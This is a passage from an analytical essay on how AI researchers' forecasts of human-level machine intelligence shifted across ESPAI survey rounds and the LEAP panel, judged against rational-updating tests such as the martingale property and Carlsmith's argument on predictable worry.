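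But a difference between two workplaces doesn't show whether anybody changed their mind after arriving, because people with similar views could have chosen similar employers. Participants at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. Sceptics pointed out that companies answerable to investors also have a reason to exaggerate.

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place almost two years after the 2023 ESPAI round and concerned the automation of AI research, so nobody was asked why they would have given an earlier date for HLMI in October 2023 than in July 2022. People may also be wrong about what would change their minds. Someone who names a benchmark as the decisive evidence may respond more to using a new model or talking with a colleague.

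To connect changes in forecasts with the reasons for them, researchers have to ask the same people about both, and do so often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that record experts' numerical forecasts and try to find out the reasons behind them. Researchers could compare forecasts from just before and just after a major release, and check whether the people who changed their forecasts mention it. The panel began in 2025, too late to cover the large fall of 2023, but researchers could use it to identify the reasons for the next one.

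## What the pattern says about how experts revise their beliefs

Most of the thirteen-year fall in the HLMI date seems to reflect a real change of opinion, but researchers may still have changed their minds too late or by too much. They were slow if the evidence that changed their minds in 2023 already existed in 2022, but they may have responded sensibly if it was new and surprising. Probability theory limits how a rational person's beliefs can change, and economists have used those limits to test forecasters in other fields.

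### Changes that a forecaster can't predict

Suppose a researcher gives HLMI by 2050 a 40% chance, and a company is about to release a new model. She thinks the model is equally likely to impress or disappoint her. She will raise her probability to 55% if it impresses her and lower it to 25% if it disappoints her. The average is 40%, so her current estimate already accounts for both possible reactions.

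Now suppose she is 80% sure that the model will impress her. The average of her possible future answers is then 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 25% = 49%. If she still says 40% today, she is leaving out her own expectation that the model will probably impress her.

This requirement, called the martingale property, is that a rational forecaster's probability for an event equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She can still think her probability is more likely to move in one direction than the other. For example, a forecaster who says 49% today might see an 80% chance that her probability will soon rise by six points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 24, which makes the expected change zero.

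The property holds for the probability that something happens by a fixed year, but not for a median date, which is ESPAI's headline figure. A researcher might give a 40% chance to HLMI arriving in 2035 and a 60% chance to 2100, and know that she will find out next year which is right. Her median date is 2100. Next year it will be either 2035 or 2100, with a weighted average of 2074, so she expects her median to move 26 years earlier on average, and she isn't making any mistake. Her probability of HLMI by 2050 is 40% today and will be either 100% or 0% next year, which still averages 40%.

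To compare researchers' revisions with this standard, we have to convert the survey's dates into probabilities for a fixed year. If the average probability rises by about one percentage point a year around these dates, respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at roughly 37% in 2016, 37% in 2022, 50% in 2023 and 55% in 2024.

### Dates that move later by themselves

If six years pass without HLMI, a forecaster who hasn't changed her view of AI should give a later date. How much later depends on how she thinks the chance of HLMI changes from year to year.

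In the simplest case, HLMI has the same chance of arriving every year until it does. A forecaster who in 2016 put the 50% date 45 years away was then assuming a chance of about 1.5% a year. If she kept that assumption in 2022, when HLMI still hadn't arrived, her 50% date would again be 45 years away, in 2067. The 2022 respondents gave 2060, which implies a constant yearly chance of about 1.8%, roughly a fifth higher.

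In terms of probability, the forecaster in 2016 gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, including a 9% chance of arriving by 2022. Her probability rises to 100% if it arrives by 2022 and falls to 45% if it doesn't. The 2022 respondents gave slightly more than 50%, so on this assumption the probability rose about six percentage points from 45%, even though the date barely changed.

But most people probably think that HLMI is very unlikely at first and becomes more likely each year as research advances. They therefore learn less from six years without it, because they didn't expect it to arrive in that time. The table shows how this changes the predicted dates for HLMI and for a hypothetical task that was predicted in 2016 to be five years away and that machines still couldn't do in 2022.

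| Chance per year | HLMI, 2016 forecast | HLMI, unchanged view in 2022 | Task, 2016 forecast | Task, unchanged view in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2061 | 2067 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Rises slowly | 2061 | 2065 | 2021 | 2026 |
| Rises steeply from zero | 2061 | 2062 | 2021 | 2025 |

The last row uses a gamma curve with a k of 2, like the curves for the invented respondents in earlier sections. The middle row uses a k of about 1.2, which fits both the 10% date (2025) and the 50% date (2061) that respondents gave in 2016.

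Even 2065 is probably too late a benchmark for the survey, because it treats the combined forecast as one person's opinion. The averaged curve of David, Anna and Ruth, the three invented respondents, reached 50% after 27.5 years. If six years pass without HLMI and each of them adjusts their own curve, their combined date moves only about a year and a half later. If one person had held that averaged curve as her own belief, her date would move seven years later, because she would learn from the delay that David, who expected HLMI soon, was less likely to be right than Ruth. The survey still weights David's and Ruth's answers equally. The revision hidden between 2016 and 2022 may therefore have been only two or three years, not seven.

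For near-term tasks the effect is large whichever curve we use. The invented task's date moves four to six years later even though nobody has become more pessimistic about the research. Similarly, a person who reaches the age at which she once expected to die can expect to live several more years. This effect may explain why some of the 15 tasks have later dates than they did in 2016.

### Forecasters who move too little or too much

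If a forecaster's last revision helps predict her next one, she isn't using all the information she has. Suppose an economist forecasts 3% growth for a particular year, then lowers her forecast to 2.6%, then 2.3%, then 2.1%. If she usually revises this way, both she and a colleague could guess from the first cut that more are coming.

In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), Nordhaus looked for this pattern in forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions should be uncorrelated, but in 50 of his 51 tests the correlation was positive. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had already examined about 1,200 adjustments that forecasters made between 1978 and 1982. They found that forecasters took in news slowly, as if they disliked large, sudden changes. Someone who publishes forecasts under her own name may well dislike looking inconsistent. ESPAI respondents have less reason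 to care, since AI Impacts doesn't publish their names with their answers and most probably take part only once.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that can also detect people who change their minds too much. It relies on the fact that learning should make a person more certain on average. They measure the uncertainty of a probability π as π(1 − π), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in π and adding up the squares. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

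E[Σ (πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)²] = E[π₀(1 − π₀) − π_T(1 − π_T)]

Here π₀ is the first probability and π_T the last.

They illustrate this with a forecaster who states the probability that two coins, tossed one after the other, will both land heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Both cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

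A forecaster whose movement is consistently larger than this overreacts to news or forgets what she knew before, while one whose movement is consistently smaller underreacts to news or clings to her starting view. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people and found about 20% too much movement.

The strength of the news may help explain why the economic forecasters changed their numbers too slowly while the geopolitical forecasters changed theirs too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, report that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI researchers do the same, they may overreact to an ordinary conference paper and underreact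 to something as informative as GPT-4.

### Two readings of 2023 and 2024

Slow updating could explain why the HLMI date fell in both 2023 and 2024. Suppose that by October 2023 the evidence already justified a date of 2042. A researcher who had said 2060 the year before might have moved only to 2047 because a bigger change felt rash, then moved the remaining five years in 2024 without learning anything new.

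They could also be sensible responses to two separate surprises. The evidence available in October 2023 may have justified a forecast of 2047 and nothing earlier, and the systems companies released in the following year may have justified a forecast another five years earlier. Both explanations fit the same survey dates.

Two falls in a row don't favour either reading much. If each revision were equally likely to go in either direction, both would be towards earlier dates a quarter of the time. Nordhaus could draw a conclusion because nearly all of his 51 tests agreed. ESPAI has three revisions, and the first moved the date by only one year.

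The test by Augenblick and Rabin also needs far more data. The rough series of probabilities for HLMI by 2047 (37%, 37%, 50% and 55%) has a total movement of about 0.02, and they advise using the test only when total movement is at least 3, about 150 times as much. They show that if a forecaster reports only an expected value, such as next year's expected inflation rate, any series of revisions could be rational, because nobody can tell whether a change is large without knowing the range of possible outcomes. A series of median dates has the same weakness.

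Each round also surveys a new sample, so sampling error can distort the apparent revisions. If the 2023 sample happened to include unusually many people who gave early dates, the fall from 2022 to 2023 would look too big and the fall from 2023 to 2024 too small. This kind of error tends to make a large revision be followed by a small or opposite one, which would partly hide any slow updating.

A group's average forecast can also change slowly even when each member reacts at once. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) found in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that individual economic forecasters typically overreact to news, while the average of their forecasts underreacts. This can happen when people learn different things at different times. Suppose half of all AI researchers try a good language model in 2023 and the other half in 2024, and each immediately moves her forecast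 date ten years earlier. The average falls by five years in 2023 and by another five in 2024. Many researchers work in subfields far from language models, so this plausibly explains at least part of the second fall in the survey answers.

Even forecasters who use all their information can be wrong in the same direction several times. *Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) shows that rational forecasters make errors that look predictable afterwards if they have to learn how the thing they are forecasting works. It demonstrates this with forecasts of interest rates and US economic growth. Nobody knows how much computing power or research it takes to automate all human work. If it takes less than most researchers believed, they will keep being surprised in the same direction until they learn this.

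If researchers in 2024 were still catching up with old evidence, we would expect the next survey to give an earlier date even without important new developments. But AI has kept advancing since then, so an earlier date could also be a response to new evidence. Frequent forecasts around a single event would be more informative, because they could show whether people revised their dates once or kept revising them for months. In 2025, forecast dates on Metaculus became later after years of getting earlier, which doesn't look like users steadily catching up.

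### Carlsmith on worry that people can see coming

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that many people, including himself, become worried about AI later than they should. A company releases a better model, people try it, and those who had dismissed the danger of an AI catastrophe start to take it seriously. This makes sense if the model is better than they expected, but if they had expected a model this good, they should have been worried already.

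He gives the example of someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". If it was, she would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Her estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But GPT-6 is far away and hard to picture, so she assumes that her estimate after seeing a scary smart model would be only 20%, and says 18% today.

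Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%, which implies a chance of catastrophe of only about 8% if such AI exists. He soon realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that when he actually faced such machines, and he more than doubled his estimate.

The martingale property limits how often this should happen. The chance that a probability will ever grow to x times its current size is at most 1/x. Someone who gives an event a 5% probability can't rationally think she is 60% likely to raise that to 10%, because her average future probability would then be at least 6%. By this rule, Carlsmith should have thought his own estimate was less than 50% likely to double.

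The limit is too loose to show anything about ESPAI's HLMI forecasts. A rational forecaster who gives HLMI by 2047 a 37% chance can have up to a two-in-three chance of raising that estimate to 55% at some point. The limit is much tighter for respondents who give extinction a 1% chance, since each of them, if rational, has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 10%. If many of them did, that would suggest their original answers were too low, but it wouldn't prove this, because the same alarming news could have raised all their estimates at once.

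Carlsmith acknowledges that the later, more vivid judgment may be the worse one. Someone with a fear of flying knows that she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on the plane, and she shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. Similarly, researchers who had just spent months with chatbots may have been too impressed by them when they answered in October 2023. Carlsmith still generally trusts his future self more than his present one, because he will have more information by then.

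Carlsmith also doubts that people's numbers come from careful calculations. Someone might say that the chance of a potato becoming president is one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later say one in 10⁴⁰, without any new evidence, just by thinking of another tiny number. When an old estimate was badly considered, he advises admitting the mistake and not letting it limit how far the new estimate can move.

Readers of the essay disputed its rule of thumb that people should usually expect to move towards what they already believe. One reader imagines someone who gives catastrophe a constant 1% chance each year until 2050 and none after that. Her probability of catastrophe falls with each year that passes without one. If the catastrophe then happens, she was moving away from the truth the whole time. This is consistent with the martingale property and shows only that steady movement in one direction is poor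 evidence of irrationality.

Another reader's objection addresses more directly why the 2022 forecasts put HLMI so late. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computing power for the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so some people concluded that progress would soon have to slow down. The reader says the true doubling time was more like six to ten months, which meant the growth could last much longer. If that is right, some people who followed the evidence closely had good reason to expect HLMI late, and they revised their forecasts because they learned something new. But this applies only to respondents who knew about such trends, and most respondents had probably given the timing of HLMI little thought.

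### Whether dates and dangers should move together

Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, while the average probability they gave to HLMI turning out extremely badly fell from 14% to 9%. These changes are consistent with each other if respondents also learned something reassuring. They may have found that language models follow ordinary instructions better than they had expected, or been encouraged that governments and companies had begun to discuss the dangers, but ESPAI had no questions about either.

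To be consistent, a respondent who thinks that safety research needs time, and who learned nothing in 2023 except that HLMI was closer, should have become more worried.

Multiplying the probability that HLMI arrives by 2050 by the probability that it eventually turns out extremely badly gives a rough probability of both. This was about 5.6% in 2022 (40% × 14%) and 4.8% in 2023 (53% × 9%). It fell only slightly because respondents in 2023 expected HLMI sooner but thought an extremely bad outcome less likely. The calculation treats the two answers as unrelated, although people who expect HLMI early may also think it more dangerous. The 2022 figure for danger is also uncertain because so many respondents left the survey before that question.

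In 2024 the HLMI date moved earlier again, and the mean probability of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. An example that Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace shows how the first change could cause the second. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance it is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You then pass the place where there would be a sign if there were no waterfall, and there is no sign. Your chance of dying rises to 10%, although you have learned nothing new about the size of waterfalls.

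The general extinction question doesn't assume that HLMI will exist, so its answers can rise in the same way. If respondents had gone from 80% to 90% sure that dangerously capable AI would ever be built, and thought it just as dangerous as before, the mean would have risen from 16.2% to 18.2%. The 80% and 90% are illustrative, because ESPAI has no question about that probability. Someone who is already 80% sure that such AI will be built can raise her estimate of extinction risk by at most a quarter of its current value, unless she also comes to think the AI is more dangerous.

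### The same experts, nine months apart

When the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began surveying the same people repeatedly in 2025, its experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also had 60 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

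Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists spread their probability across the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

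| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The expert average rose by only a fifth of a level, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. Large downward revisions therefore offset most of the large upward ones.

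This question is better for testing rational updating than ESPAI's dates are. The expected level is an average over possible outcomes, so the martingale property applies to it. Panelists also give a probability for each outcome, which shows how uncertain they are. But after only two rounds, the small rise could be a reasonable response to nine months of news.

The wave also included a new question about when AGI will arrive, so there are no earlier answers to compare. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expect this to happen if it does. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability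 and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median year among superforecasters was 2047.

These years assume that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI has arrived. If we include the 20% chance that it won't, the experts' forecasts reach a 50% chance only by the late 2050s. In the 2024 round, ESPAI respondents gave 2042 for a milestone that also includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The panel's experts may be more cautious than conference authors, the form of the question may make a big difference, or the panelists may agree only some years after the technology arrives.

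ESPAI invites everyone with a recent paper at a leading venue, whereas LEAP selects prominent people, and most of its experts aren't computer scientists. The mix of professions may not matter much, since only 32 of 408 comparisons between LEAP's expert groups in its first three waves showed a significant difference, about what chance would produce. Practice could matter more, because LEAP's members forecast every month, explain their reasoning and know that someone will check their answers. Grace and colleagues warn that conference authors, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skills.

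### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

AI nearly reached one of the panel's short-term forecasts before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. Task length is the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, eighteen days after the survey opened, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is one measurement of one model, but nearly eight months of the forecast period remained.

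The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an earlier check. It ran from June to October 2022, overlapping with the second ESPAI round and ending just before ChatGPT came out. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, many of them specialists in catastrophic risks such as pandemics or nuclear war, forecast individually and then tried to persuade each other in teams. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3% and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%, a gap that months of argument hardly narrowed.

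In 2025 the institute compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with what had happened. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The experts had given AI about a 9% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters about 2%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The experts did better on this question, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the subjects in the tournament. Accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to how much long-term risk a forecaster saw.

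If conference authors were as surprised as these forecasters, they had good reason to bring their dates forward after 2022, which supports the view that they were responding to real news. But people who learn too slowly from earlier surprises also keep being surprised in the same direction, and the METR forecast suggests that some experts still expected too little progress in 2026. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what a careful forecaster should have expected from the evidence available at the time. That is hard to judge because few past forecasts have known outcomes, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* names as one of the field's main weaknesses.

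How accurate experts have been so far also depends on the milestone. Experts in 2022 underestimated how well AI would do in mathematics, while Zhang and colleagues found that the 2016 ESPAI respondents were slightly too optimistic about a different set of tasks. Neither result shows whether 2042 is too early or too late a forecast for HLMI.
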